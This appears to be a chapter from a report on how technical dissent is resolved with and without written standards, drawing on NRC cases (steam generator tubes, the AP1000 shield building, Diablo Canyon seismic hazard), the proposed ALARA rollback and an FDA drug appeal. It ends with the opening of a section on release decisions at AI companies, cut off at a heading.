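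Experiments settle some disputes without a rule for interpreting the results. Someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that decision requires a criterion.

A criterion chosen during a dispute can also be more than an opinion. Reviewers can borrow one from another field or country, or set one before they see the test results. It is most important that they choose it before they know which side it favours. A criterion chosen after the results come in deserves much more suspicion, even if nobody has yet filed a dissent.

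Managers keep considerable discretion even when a written standard exists, because someone has to decide whether it applies and whether to waive it. Even without a standard, a dispute need not go back to the manager who caused it if the reviewers are outsiders with no stake in the result.

### Four kinds of dispute

Whether a standard can settle a technical dispute depends on what the dispute is about.

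| Question in dispute | Example | Can a written standard settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone meet a rule? | Did the owner inspect as many tubes as the licence requires? | Usually, if the rule is precise |
| Is a method valid? | Does a computer model predict how a new kind of wall will break? | Only if the standard covers that method and that kind of wall |
| Is the rule good enough? | Does a limit on thinning keep cracked tubes from bursting? | No, unless a higher rule states what the limit must achieve |
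| How much risk is acceptable? | Is a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a large release tolerable? | No, though it can record what someone decided earlier |

Disputes often combine several of these questions, and both sides have reasons to present one as another. A manager who wants to end an argument about whether a rule is good enough can reply that the plant meets the rule. A dissenter who thinks a risk is too high may look for a broken rule, because reviewers find that complaint easiest to uphold.

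### Hopenfeld and the cracked tubes

In a pressurised-water reactor, hot coolant runs through thousands of thin tubes in the steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water. If a tube breaks, radioactive coolant can escape through the steam system, bypassing the containment building. About 11 such breaks had occurred worldwide by 2000, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Voltage-Based Alternative Repair Criteria*, the report of the group that reviewed Joram Hopenfeld's dissent.

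The NRC required owners to repair or retire any tube that had lost more than 40 percent of its wall thickness. The rule dated from a time when the main problem was even thinning of the metal. Later the tubes began to develop narrow cracks, and inspectors' electrical test could find most of the larger cracks but could not reliably measure their depth. The agency could either make owners retire every tube with a suspicious signal or adopt a different criterion. In 1995 the staff told owners that cracked tubes could stay in service if the cracks were surrounded by the plates that hold the tubes in place and the test signal was below 1 volt for smaller tubes or 2 volts for larger ones.

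Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, had objected in December 1991, after widespread cracking at the Trojan plant in Oregon. The staff had approved similar criteria there. He feared that if a main steam pipe broke, the sudden drop in pressure would make many cracked tubes leak at once, and the operators could run out of cooling water. In July 2000, more than eight years later, the executive director for operations asked the ACRS for advice. Four of its members and a professor from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology met for five days that October and heard from both sides.

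The staff estimated that a broken steam pipe would lead to a release that bypassed the containment about 7 times in 10 million years of operation. Hopenfeld estimated once in 10,000 years, about 140 times higher. They differed mainly because the staff expected the operators to fail once in a thousand such accidents, while Hopenfeld expected them to fail nearly every time. The reviewers found that the chance of operator failure depended on how many tubes broke. The staff's figure was reasonable for one tube, but the chance rose to as much as 1 in 50 with ten tubes and 1 in 5 with fifteen. No operating reactor had had such an accident, so nobody knew how many tubes would break.

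No regulation could supply that number. The reviewers took Hopenfeld's claims one at a time.

| Hopenfeld's claim | What the reviewers concluded |
|---|---|
| Shock waves and vibration would open more cracks | The claim had merit, and the staff did not contest it |
| Jets from a cracked tube would cut through its neighbours | Unlikely, judging by the staff's experiments, which the staff should finish |
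| Escaping fluid would reopen cracks that corrosion had plugged | The staff's answer was persuasive, except where the support plates might move |
| The support plates could lift and damage the tubes | Plausible, and the staff had no analysis to refute it |
| The staff's figure for the release of radioactive iodine was unsound | Correct, because the figure did not fit the data |

Testimony from Robert Spence, another NRC engineer, made the first claim much more believable. He described sudden losses of pressure, with sonic booms and violent shaking, during tests before reactors had started operating. He had been present at one in the early 1970s and said people in the control room had trouble even talking to each other. The staff's computer models included none of this.

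The reviewers reanalysed the data for the iodine claim. When pressure drops suddenly, iodine enters the coolant much faster, and the staff assumed that the rate always rose by a factor of 500. The reviewers' cautious estimate was 135 when the coolant already held as much iodine as plants are commonly allowed, but 628 when it held a hundredth of that, so the staff's figure was too high in the first case and too low in the second. The reviewers warned against relying on their own formula as well, because it had no physical theory behind it.

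The reviewers judged all this by asking whether the staff had checked a model against relevant data, whether a scale model had the right proportions, and whether the staff had varied their assumptions over the plausible range. No NRC rule fixed these tests for the dispute, but engineers on either side would accept them, so the verdicts were more than personal opinions. The tests are better at showing that an analysis is weak than how much the weakness matters. The reviewers could not say how much risk the voltage criteria added in the worst accidents, but they approved the criteria as "sufficiently conservative as an interim measure". That was a judgement about acceptable risk, and another group might have judged differently.

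The full committee endorsed the report, and the staff drew up an action plan that the committee was still tracking in its *Resolution of Certain Items Identified by the ACRS in NUREG-1740* (2004). By September 2007 every US pressurised-water reactor had new licence requirements. According to the NRC's *Issue 163*, the tubes must now withstand three times the normal pressure difference across their walls and 1.4 times the difference in a design accident. Total accident leakage must also stay within what the plant's safety analysis assumed, which addresses Hopenfeld's main concern. The agency acknowledged that the earlier requirements "did not necessarily ensure" that tubes were sound.

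Hopenfeld's dissent therefore helped to produce the adequate standard that was missing when it began, though this took nearly 16 years. The dissent wasn't solely responsible, because the industry had committed to a similar programme in 1997. Plants that already used the voltage criteria could keep them.

### Ma and the shield building

John Ma, a senior structural engineer at the NRC, did have a written code to cite. His dispute was over the shield building of Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor, which surrounds the steel containment vessel, protects it from tornado debris and supports a large tank of emergency cooling water. The building's cylindrical wall consists mostly of two steel plates with concrete between them, joined by steel ties. The ties are close together in about 40 percent of the wall and about three times farther apart in the other 60 percent.

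In a laboratory test, a sample with widely spaced ties broke suddenly when pushed perpendicular to the plates. Engineers call this a brittle failure. They prefer ductile structures, which bend and absorb energy before they break.

In late 2010 Ma refused to concur in the staff's draft safety evaluation. The NRC's *Redacted Version of the non-concurrence package* (2010) includes both his objection and the reply. He cited the American Concrete Institute's code for nuclear structures, which NRC guidance endorses, and argued that the wall did not meet key parts of it. Thomas Bergman, the manager who replied, made several points:

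- The code is not a regulatory requirement, so Westinghouse could show that the building was safe in another way.
- The committee that wrote the code did not have steel-and-concrete walls of this kind in mind.
- Westinghouse's calculations showed that the wall would not suffer lasting deformation in the safe shutdown earthquake.
- At about three times that load, the ductile sections would yield first and so protect the brittle ones.

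Bergman also credited Ma and other staff with important improvements, including more ties, thicker plates and a redesigned roof. They had not agreed that the design had improved enough.

The agency's own consultants were closer to Ma's view, but they also showed that the code could settle little of the dispute. Frank Vecchio wrote that the code was meant to make structures fail in a ductile way but did not specify how ductile they must be. The relevant chapter mainly covered frames, not shells like this building. He added that there was no generally accepted test of ductility anywhere. New Zealand had proposed that a structure should survive four cycles of movement at four times the distance at which it starts to yield, without losing more than a fifth of its strength. Vecchio thought three cycles at three times that distance would be enough for the shield building.

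Two other consultants, Thomas Hsu and Y. L. Mo, gave the best argument for ductility. A Florida company had made roof beams without the steel reinforcement that the code required, because tests showed that they could carry the predicted load. A factory roof made of these beams collapsed one night in a storm. Wind had lifted the roof, and welds had fixed the ends of the beams in place, but the tests had included neither condition. Ductility protects a building against forces that nobody predicted, so a calculation using predicted forces can't show that it is unnecessary.

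Bergman answered that the margin was large enough to absorb a lot of uncertainty. This was reasonable, but it relied on computer models of a type of construction that the NRC had never reviewed on this scale. In 2011 the agency said that further calculations had uncovered "additional technical issues", some of them about the shield building (World Nuclear News, *AP1000 concerns for NRC*). Westinghouse had to resolve these issues before certification. They were a reason to trust the margin less, though they did not show that the wall was unsafe.

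The case also bears on the idea that reviewers should fix a criterion in advance. According to Ma, Westinghouse had proposed the test methods and pass marks for both kinds of wall section, and the NRC had accepted them. After the brittle failure, he wrote, the staff and two consultants agreed that Westinghouse should redesign the section. Westinghouse kept it and sent a written justification instead, and the NRC accepted the design. A criterion chosen before the results did not decide the matter because managers were free to accept a different argument, as they were with the shuttle program's waivers.

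In 2012, after the NRC had certified the design, Ma filed a DPO calling the building unsafe. The office director rejected it in February 2015. In his appeal, reproduced in the NRC's *DPO Case File for DPO-2012-002*, Ma complained that the panel had called the wall safe without stating its acceptance criteria, and so had offered "only opinions". His complaint is an argument for codified standards.

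On aircraft impact, however, the agency did have a criterion. Ma pointed out that the walls in the other analyses he had collected were about six feet thick, while this one was three feet. Resistance to punching through grows with the square of the thickness, so he estimated that the AP1000 wall was about a quarter as strong. The group advising on the appeal replied that his formula came from a construction code for ordinary loads and ignored the steel plates. The NRC's aircraft rule requires designers to use realistic analysis, and the criterion in the guidance is whether the aircraft would go through the wall. Westinghouse, the NRC's research office and the panel's consultant each found that it would not.

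The agency had the better argument here because Ma applied the wrong criterion. But all three teams modelled the building similarly, so their results were not fully independent.

Ma later filed another dissent, about the reactor building in NuScale's smaller design. He wanted it to meet the standard earthquake design practice for ordinary buildings. The agency dismissed that dissent in April 2021, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC Must Act to Ensure the NuScale Reactor Building*.

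### When the standard is the problem

A standard can be wrong. The 40 percent rule for steam generator tubes was written for even thinning, and it was a poor guide to cracks that inspectors could not measure. If the NRC had heard only dissents that cited a rule violation, it could have turned Hopenfeld's away much more easily, because his main complaint was about what the agency allowed.

A panel can also use a standard to avoid the engineering question. Ma was worried about a brittle wall, and the wall would behave the same way whether or not the concrete code was legally binding. Bergman went on to discuss the engineering, but a busier manager could have stopped at the legal point. The Diablo Canyon ruling on the licence likewise left undone a calculation that would have answered Peck's concern.

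Many standards are too vague to settle a dispute. One of the NRC's general design criteria requires the boundary that contains the reactor's coolant to have "an extremely low probability of abnormal leakage". Hopenfeld and the staff could each claim to be applying that criterion or the "adequate protection" standard. A vague standard is still better for a dissenter than none, because the dissenter can ask managers to explain how their decision meets it.

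The organisation being challenged may also be able to rewrite the standard. The NRC staff issued the voltage criteria to owners across the country in 1995, while Hopenfeld's dissent was still unresolved. They had a good reason, since the old rule no longer worked, but it shows that a written limit a dissenter relies on can change before the dispute is resolved.

### Replacing "as low as reasonably achievable"

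The NRC is now proposing a much larger change of this kind. For decades it has set limits on radiation doses and required owners to keep doses below those limits "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). This principle rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is completely safe. On that assumption, any easily avoidable dose is a small but pointless risk.

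In *Linear No-Threshold Model and Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (2021), the NRC rejected three petitions about its use of the model. Under Executive Order 14300, the agency then had to reconsider both the model and ALARA and to consider fixed limits. Its July 2026 proposal would keep the model, as the physics organisation AIP reports, but remove ALARA. Owners would instead follow a "graded approach", taking set precautions that become stricter as doses near the limits.

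This is consistent, because one can believe that a tiny dose carries a tiny risk and still decide that the risk is too small to regulate. But that decision is about how much risk to accept, which evidence about radiation can't settle alone.

The NRC justifies the proposal partly by arguing that ALARA involves "excessive subjectivity" and invites inconsistent enforcement. Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) reports that Ho Nieh, the chairman, compared ALARA to a second rule on top of a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit. The NRC's argument is close to the case for codified standards, which is that owners, inspectors and dissenters could all check a fixed threshold without arguing about what is reasonable.

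But the fixed rule would settle more disputes partly because it would narrow what a dissenter can argue about. Suppose workers at a plant receive a fifth of the annual dose limit, and an inspector notices that moving a shield would halve their dose at almost no cost. Under ALARA, the inspector can say that the owner is not meeting a requirement. Under the new approach, the inspector would probably have to show that the dose had crossed a threshold that called for the shield.

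The practical effect may be modest at first. The agency says the dose limits would stay the same and expects existing owners to comply with the new rule without changing their programmes. It estimates total savings of about $10.5 million a year. But the limits would become more flexible. Workers could exceed some annual limits if their doses over several years stayed low enough, and some sites could ask for higher public limits. The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

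An NRC employee who thinks the proposal to remove ALARA is a mistake can dissent, but can't cite ALARA as the standard, because the agency is removing it. The only fixed standard above it is "adequate protection". Nuclear News' *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reports that more than 550 people joined a public meeting in August and that the staff ran out of time for their questions. In the letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee, Kaptur and Murray asked what results would make the agency restore a requirement it had removed. The NRC should answer this before the rule takes effect, so that future dissenters have something to measure the change against.

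### What dissent can do without a standard

A dissent can force an organisation to give reasons even without a written standard. Before Hopenfeld's review, the staff could use a factor of 500 for iodine without anyone outside the office asking why. When the staff had to defend the factor, the reviewers found that the defence rested on a misreading of the data.

Dissent can also lead to new analysis. The panel on Ma's DPO had a consultant run a separate model of an aircraft hitting the shield building. On the panel's recommendation, inspectors spent parts of 2015 and 2016 examining Westinghouse's work on the water tank above the reactor, which Ma feared would collapse onto the containment. They concluded that the tank's inner wall would hold. Ma lost on this point, but his objection gave the agency better grounds for its position.

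Finally, dissent leaves a record. Anyone can now read what Vecchio, Hsu and Mo told the NRC about brittle walls, which would matter a lot if a similar wall ever failed. But Westinghouse was still marking its commercial secrets in the file in July 2018, six years after Ma filed. The public version leaves out many of the numbers, so outsiders can follow the argument but can't check much of it.

These benefits depend heavily on who reviews the dissent. Hopenfeld's reviewers came from outside the office whose work he challenged, and they told the staff that parts of their analysis were indefensible. If that office had reviewed its own iodine figure, it could have given reasons, ordered a study and filed the papers without changing anything. Independence therefore matters more when there is no written standard, because there is less to constrain a biased reviewer.

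### How the FDA handles scientific disputes

The Food and Drug Administration has a process for disputes that no fixed criterion can settle. An employee who disagrees with a scientific decision first raises the disagreement through the management chain of the centre that made the decision. The employee can then appeal to an agency-wide board led by the chief scientist. The board mainly reviews whether the centre followed its procedures and properly considered the employee's evidence. It then advises the commissioner, who makes the final decision.

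The best-known test came in 2016 and concerned eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Boys with this disease make almost no dystrophin, a muscle protein. In one study of 12 patients, the drug raised the average level from 0.16 percent of normal to 0.44 percent. The law allowed early approval if a change like this was "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit to patients. Seven of the 13 members of an outside advisory committee voted that the company had not shown this. Janet Woodcock, who headed the agency's drug centre, decided to approve the drug anyway. Ellis Unger, a senior official under her, appealed.

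The board criticised how early Woodcock became involved, but the commissioner, Robert Califf, deferred to her judgement. The FDA approved eteplirsen that September and required the company to run another trial to test whether the drug helped patients. The agency also published the internal memoranda, so outside scientists could read Unger's case alongside Woodcock's.

The result supports the worry that, without a fixed criterion, the choice goes back to managers. Unger had a full hearing, but Woodcock, the official he was challenging, still prevailed. She was entitled to make the decision, and the board's role was to review procedure rather than replace her scientific judgement with its own, so the review could hardly have ended differently. The NRC's review of Hopenfeld's dissent was better in this respect, because outside experts examined the science and told the agency which of its analyses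 to redo.

Setting a required level of dystrophin before the trial would have made either Woodcock's decision much harder to defend or Unger's appeal much harder to bring. But experts disagreed about how much dystrophin a patient needs, so they could have disputed any number written in advance for the same reason.

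## Recording the range of expert opinion instead of ruling on it

When qualified experts disagree about the facts or the models, an organisation can collect the views that the evidence reasonably supports, give each one a weight, and calculate the risk from all of them together, without deciding which expert is right. Nuclear plants do this for earthquakes through a structured process named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). At Diablo Canyon, a geophysicist who disagreed with PG&E, the plant's owner, presented his views at a public workshop. PG&E's experts used some of his ideas but rejected his main claim, and his highest estimate of the chance that an earthquake will damage a reactor core is now about 47 times theirs.

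### Proponents, evaluators and reviewers

Studies of earthquake hazard used to give inconsistent results, and the committee spent four years working out a common way to use expert judgement. The NRC published its report in 1997. The current NRC guidelines, from 2018, keep the report's main idea that different people should argue for a model, judge it and check the judgement.

| Role | Task |
|---|---|
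| Proponent | Argues for a particular model and answers challenges to it |
| Evaluator | Judges all the relevant data and models impartially, then combines the defensible ones |
| Peer reviewer | Follows the study from start to finish and checks that the evaluators considered the relevant views without bias |

The process has four levels. At Level 1, a small team of evaluators reviews the existing work. At Level 2, the team also consults outside experts, and at Level 3 it holds formal workshops where proponents defend their models. At Level 4, several evaluators each build their own model and a facilitator combines them. All four levels require peer review and full documentation, but a regulator can have more confidence in a higher-level study because more people have challenged it.

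A Level 3 study usually goes as follows:

1. The sponsor, typically the plant's owner, appoints the evaluators and the peer reviewers.
2. The evaluators gather the data, look for gaps and hold a workshop on which questions affect the hazard most.
3. Proponents present rival models at a second workshop, where the evaluators and other experts question them.
4. The evaluators decide which models are defensible, give each a weight and calculate a preliminary hazard. A third workshop examines which choices drive the result.
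5. The evaluators revise the model and document it in enough detail for an outsider to reproduce the calculation. The peer reviewers then write a closure letter stating whether the study met its aim.

The aim is to capture the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The NRC's *Pacific Gas & Electric Company; Diablo Canyon Nuclear Power Plant* (2025) defines the centre as the median, the body as the 16th to 84th percentiles and the range as the 5th to 95th. The weight evaluators give each model expresses how well they think the evidence supports it, so ten experts who trained together and share an opinion don't automatically count ten times.

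### Logic trees and hazard curves

Evaluators organise the models in a logic tree. Each fork is an uncertain question, each branch is a possible answer, and the weights of the branches at a fork add up to one. One fork in PG&E's tree is the question of which faults are pushing up the Irish Hills, where the plant stands.

| Answer | Weight |
|---|---|
| The San Luis Bay fault to the south and the Los Osos fault to the north both lift the hills | 40% |
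| Mainly the San Luis Bay fault and its neighbours, sloping down at about 45 degrees | 40% |
| Mainly the Los Osos fault, sloping down at about 50 degrees | 20% |

Another fork covers how fast the nearby Hosgri fault moves. Analysts multiply the weights along each path through the tree, so a path along a 40 percent branch and then a 50 percent branch has a weight of 20 percent.

Analysts calculate a hazard curve for each path through the tree. The curve gives the yearly chance that shaking at the site will exceed each possible strength. The spread between the curves shows how much the experts' disagreement affects the estimated hazard.

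In this invented example, three models give the yearly chance that shaking exceeds a plant's design level.

| Model | Weight | Chance per 100,000 years | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| High | 0.1 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Weighted mean | | | 3.5 |

The high model has a tenth of the weight but contributes 57 percent of the estimated hazard. If the evaluators drop it, the remaining weights become two thirds and one third, and the mean falls by roughly half, to about 1.7 in 100,000. The median stays at 1 in 100,000, so someone who looked only at the median would not notice the change.

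The same arithmetic makes the method easy to abuse. Suppose somebody proposes a model in which the chance is 1 in 100 a year, and the evaluators give it a weight of 1 percent to be polite. That model alone adds 10 in 100,000 to the mean, almost three times as much as the other models combined. Evaluators therefore need the power to exclude a model. Under the guidelines, their work "need not be inclusive of all available interpretations", and they must remove any they find not credible.

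Excluding a model can thus matter more than any other choice in the tree, and it matters most for the most extreme models.

### PG&E's study and its update

PG&E's post-Fukushima restudy of the earthquake hazard was a Level 3 study that ran from June 2011 to March 2015 and included three public workshops in San Luis Obispo. Peter Bird, a geophysicist at the University of California, Los Angeles, spoke at the 2012 workshop about how the region is being squeezed.

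Bird was concerned about thrust faults, on which one block of rock rides up over another along a gentle slope. A plant on the upper block can shake especially hard because the fault runs beneath it. Four faults contribute most of the hazard in PG&E's study. The Hosgri and the Shoreline are strike-slip faults, whose sides slide past each other horizontally. The Los Osos and the San Luis Bay are reverse faults, which, like thrust faults, push one block up over the other, but PG&E mostly modelled them with steeper slopes than Bird's thrust faults.

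According to the NRC, PG&E's evaluators built elements of Bird's view into the model that gives the San Luis Bay fault the main role. They also added 18 hypothetical faults to represent undiscovered ones, including some thrust faults, with earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1. The peer reviewers approved the fault model, and the NRC accepted it in 2016. Two years later PG&E combined the hazard curves with estimates of how likely the plant's equipment was to fail at each level of shaking, and put the chance of an earthquake damaging a reactor core at 3 in 100,000 a year.

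A 2022 California law led to the 2024 update. It let the plant run until 2030, five years past its planned closure, on condition that PG&E reassess the earthquake risk. PG&E did a Level 1 study in about seven months, and Maureen Zawalick, a PG&E vice president, summarised the results in a letter to the state (Zawalick (2025), in *Pacific Gas and Electric Company's Response to California Public Utility Commission*). The evaluators estimate the Hosgri fault's speed from four sites. Because of new measurements at one of them, an offset slope on the sea floor, they raised its weight from 0.2 to 0.5. The estimated average speed rose by 26 percent, to 2.14 millimetres a year.

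The shaking that the plant's equipment is sensitive to rose by only 3 to 4 percent. PG&E calculated that the total chance of core damage, from earthquakes and other causes, was still below its benchmark of 10 in 100,000 a year. Its evaluators had also considered Bird's arguments and decided they did not justify any change.

### Bird's estimate

On 4 March 2024, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, Friends of the Earth and the Environmental Working Group petitioned the NRC to close the plant immediately. They relied on Bird, whom they had hired as their expert. His argument, which he developed over the following year, runs roughly as follows:

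1. The Irish Hills are not a rigid block that faults lift from the sides, as PG&E assumed. Their rock layers are tightly folded, so thrust faults hidden inside the hills are probably active too.
2. New thrust faults form at a slope of about 25 degrees, whereas PG&E's models used slopes of 45 to 80 degrees.
3. Rock layers, gravity measurements and satellite positioning data suggest that the thrust faults beneath the hills slip by a total of 2.0 to 2.8 millimetres a year.
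4. In January 2024 a magnitude 7.5 thrust earthquake struck Japan's Noto Peninsula, with an average slip of 2 metres. At 2.0 to 2.8 millimetres a year, the faults under the hills would build up that much slip every 715 to 1,000 years.
5. Such an earthquake would shake the plant hard enough to damage a core, so the yearly chance of core damage is 100 to 140 in 100,000.

The second step uses a standard friction formula, in which the slope is half the angle whose tangent is 1/f, where f is the rock's friction coefficient. A typical f of 0.85 gives a slope of 25 degrees. For a given rate of uplift, a gentler fault has to slip faster and has a larger area that can break. Bird calculates that the rate of earthquake activity is inversely proportional to the square of the sine of the slope. Using 50 degrees instead of 25 would therefore understate the rate by a factor of 3.3, and using 80 degrees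 by a factor of 5.4.

The last step is the weakest because it treats core damage as certain in every such earthquake, whereas PG&E estimated how likely the equipment was to fail.

### The NRC's reply

In May 2024, the agency initially concluded that it had already examined these issues and did not need to accept the petition. It changed its mind in August, after Bird had submitted more material and spoken at a public meeting, but saw no reason for an immediate shutdown. On 26 June 2025 it denied the petition in decision DD-25-01, calling Bird's core damage figure "not credible".

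| Bird's evidence | The NRC's answer |
|---|---|
| An offshore thrust fault probably runs under the hills | It would be 70 to 100 kilometres long and faster than the Hosgri, so surveys would very probably have found it |
| Gravity is weak over the hills, which suggests a deep root of thickened crust | A published study attributes the weak gravity to light rocks near the surface |
| Satellite data show 2 millimetres a year of compression across the hills | The area has few stations, and other known faults could absorb some of the compression |
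| The Noto earthquake is a fair comparison | Two plates are colliding at Noto at 14 to 16.5 millimetres a year, while those near Diablo Canyon mostly slide past each other |

The dispute over gravity matters because it determines how much faulting the slow rise of the hills implies. Marine terraces show that the hills are rising at only 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres a year. Bird argues that this is consistent with his faults because the crust floats on the denser rock below, so for every metre the hills rise, the root beneath them grows by six. In that case, uplift of 0.17 millimetres a year means that the crust is thickening by about 1.2 millimetres a year, which would require 2.8 millimetres of annual slip on a fault sloping at 25 degrees. If the hills have no such root, the estimate doesn't hold. The NRC's argument is stronger, since the study it cites, by the scientists who mapped the gravity,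 attributes the weak gravity to young sedimentary rocks.

The agency also noted that records show only two earthquakes of about magnitude 5 near the hills, in 1913 and 1916. The absence of a giant earthquake is weak evidence against Bird's view, because if giant earthquakes happened at random every 715 years on average, there would be an 86 percent chance of seeing none in 110 years. The shortage of moderate earthquakes is better evidence, because they usually far outnumber large ones, though some faults are quiet between major ruptures.

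The NRC's other answers were less convincing. Bird said that his total did not depend on one undiscovered fault, because several smaller ones could share the slip. The agency responded by pointing to a scenario in PG&E's model in which the Hosgri and San Luis Bay faults break together, but most of the movement in that scenario is horizontal, so it hardly represents what he had in mind. The decision did not answer his friction argument, though it should have. A plausible reply is that compression can restart old faults that formed at a steeper angle, as the agency says happened at Noto.

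In San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace's *Comments on Proposed Director's Decision Regarding Seismic Core Damage Frequency* (2025), Bird and the groups' lawyers complained that the agency had repeated PG&E's reasoning without engaging with his. This is partly fair, because the agency relied heavily on its own 2016 approval of the model Bird was challenging. But it did examine the gravity, satellite and rock-layer evidence in detail.

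### How much weight would have mattered

The NRC had to grant or deny the petition, so it asked whether Bird's number was credible. Analysts using a logic tree would instead decide how much weight to give it. A simple calculation would combine PG&E's estimate of 3 in 100,000 with Bird's estimate of 140 in 100,000, according to the weight given to each.

| Weight on Bird's estimate | Mean yearly chance of core damage, per 100,000 |
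|---|---|
| 0% | 3 |
| 1% | 4.4 |
| 5% | 9.9 |
| 10% | 16.7 |
| 71% | 100 |

Giving Bird's estimate a weight of about 5 percent would raise the risk from earthquakes alone to the benchmark that PG&E uses for all causes. The weight would have to be about twice as large if only half of the earthquakes in Bird's estimate damaged a core. This weighted average is crude because PG&E's figure already includes some thrust faulting.

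The petitioners argued that a risk of the size Bird estimated, at least 100 in 100,000 a year, called for immediate shutdown under the NRC's guidance. This calculation reaches 100 only if Bird is judged more likely right than not. The agency's rebuttals make that very hard to believe, so the NRC was right to refuse to close the plant. But the rebuttals don't clearly show that Bird's chance of being right was below 5 percent. A reviewer who put it at 5 percent would have had good reason to ask PG&E for more fieldwork or stronger equipment, neither of which the petition requested.

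### The state panel's different complaint

California has its own review panel, which includes experts from the state's geological survey, its coastal commission and San Luis Obispo County, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's web page *Diablo Canyon Independent Peer Review Panel (IPRP)*. The panel attended the workshops for the 2015 study, but PG&E did not include it in those for the 2024 update, and the panel saw the result only after PG&E had finished.

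In *IPRP Report No. 16*, Seitz, Johnson and colleagues (August 2024) agreed with PG&E that the sea-floor slope gave the best estimate of the Hosgri fault's speed, 2.6 millimetres a year, but they wanted to give that estimate all the weight instead of half. The other three sites gave slower speeds, but they recorded movement over much longer periods, and the panel thought the fault might have sped up since. If so, averaging old, uncertain figures with a good recent one would understate the current hazard.

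PG&E replied in January 2025 that slip measured over hundreds of thousands of years covers many more earthquakes and smooths out temporary variations, so the older sites might give the correct average. It kept those sites in its analysis because its job was to represent the whole range of defensible views.

Usually a critic wants to add a model and the owner wants to leave it out. Here the critics wanted to remove views that lowered the hazard estimate, while the owner defended the wider range. The panel's request was less extreme than "all the weight" suggests, since the 2.6 figure has its own uncertainty of 0.9 either way.

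The panel's stronger point was that PG&E had been inconsistent in choosing its evidence. In *Independent Peer Review Panel Response To PG&E's 2024 Updated Seismic Assessment* (Seitz, Dawson and Johnson, February 2026), the panel noted that PG&E had left out a 2016 study done for the NRC, which found that the Hosgri fault might have sped up, because the study relied on simplifying assumptions. Yet PG&E still used an older site, San Simeon, where the estimate of the fault's speed depends on a reconstruction of an ancient shoreline. The panel called this an "apparent legacy data bias". The suspicion is reasonable, particularly because the people who did the update had also worked on the 2015 study, and people tend to examine a new result more sceptically than one they have already accepted.

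The effect on the hazard is small. PG&E told a state safety committee that the panel's preferred speed would raise the plant's main measure of shaking to 6 percent above the 2015 figure instead of 3 percent. The panel asked PG&E to show the calculation, explain why it had widened the published uncertainty at the sea-floor site by 10 metres in each direction, and consider a study of the Casmalia fault, south of the plant.

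The Casmalia study may matter most for Bird's argument. It found that a hidden thrust fault under the Casmalia Hills slips at 5.6 to 6.7 millimetres a year, more than ten times the 0.5 that PG&E had assumed. Seitz and colleagues thought these hills might be a useful comparison for the Irish Hills, which have a similar shape and orientation. PG&E has doubts about the study and plans to examine it in its long-term research programme. The panel agreed that the doubts needed follow-up work, but it wanted PG&E to treat the result as defensible until someone showed that it was wrong. The finding makes Bird's idea harder to dismiss as implausible, though it does not prove that a similar fault lies under the plant. The NRC's denial did not discuss the finding.

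The panel has not assessed Bird's case. It postponed the matter in August 2024 because his exchange with the NRC was ongoing, and its 2026 response dealt only with PG&E's update. The panel's experts stressed that they were reviewers and that PG&E was responsible for evaluating and combining the models.

### Who chooses the weights

In a formal dissent at the NRC, the head of the office that took the disputed position normally decides. In the SSHAC process, the plant's owner pays the evaluators who choose the weights. Their conflict of interest is limited because they have to publish their reasons and peer reviewers follow the work throughout, but the owner also selects and pays the peer reviewers. A regulator could reduce the problem by appointing one or two of the reviewers itself.

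A proponent has some advantages over an NRC dissenter. Bird argued his case in public, before specialists who were supposed to be impartial, while PG&E was still building the model. The evaluators included parts of his view in the calculation, even though they gave most of the weight to other views. Michael Peck's dissent about the plant's licence, by contrast, could only be upheld or rejected. Weighting also didn't suit his dispute, because a regulator can't sensibly give one reading of a licence a 40 percent weight.

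Neither process lets a minority force its position on the organisation. If the evaluators judge a model not credible, they leave it out, and its proponent cannot appeal within the study. Bird had to file a petition, and the NRC office that decided it had already accepted PG&E's study. A dissenting NRC employee at least has the right to appeal to someone outside that office.

Evaluators could give a minority more influence, without letting it determine the hazard estimate, by publishing what the result would be if an excluded model had a weight of 1, 5 or 10 percent. They would do this whenever they exclude a model that a qualified proponent has defended at a workshop. Readers would then know whether the exclusion mattered. SSHAC studies already calculate how sensitive the hazard is to each choice, so the extra work would be modest. The peer reviewers should pick which excluded models qualify,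 because the evaluators have a reason to skip those that would call their exclusions into question.

### Someone still has to decide

Even with a range of estimates, the regulator has to choose which figure to compare with its limit. In the invented example, the median is 1 in 100,000, the mean is 3.5 in 100,000 and the 95th percentile is 20 in 100,000. If the limit were 10 in 100,000, the plant would pass on the median or the mean but fail on the 95th percentile. The choice depends on how cautious the regulator wants to be when experts disagree, which is a policy question that the evaluators have no special authority to answer.

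Keeping the steps apart still makes a manager's decision easier to criticise. A manager who wants the plant to run can say openly that a small chance of Bird being right is acceptable, and others can criticise that judgement. It is harder to criticise a manager who says the experts have settled the matter.

The NRC renewed both of Diablo Canyon's operating licences on 2 April 2026, six weeks after the state panel sent its latest requests. The licences now expire on 2 November 2044 for the first reactor and 26 August 2045 for the second, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves Diablo Canyon license renewal, extension* (2026). However, the 2022 state law requires the California legislature to approve any operation after 2030. In August 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom said he would not push for an extension that year and would leave the question to his successor, who takes office in January 2027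 (Hanna, 2026, *Newsom says he won't push for a Diablo Canyon extension this year*).

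## Dissent channels and release decisions at AI companies

Diablo Canyon's owner needed the NRC's permission to keep its reactors running, but no US law requires an AI company to get a licence before releasing a model. The company decides whether the model is safe enough. At OpenAI and Anthropic, senior executives make that decision with advice from safety staff, and the board can overrule it. Employees can report breaches of the safety rules, but neither company's published framework provides for an independent review and a reasoned answer when an employee thinks a risk judgement is wrong. Google DeepMind publishes less about how it handles disagreement.

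### Who recommends and who decides

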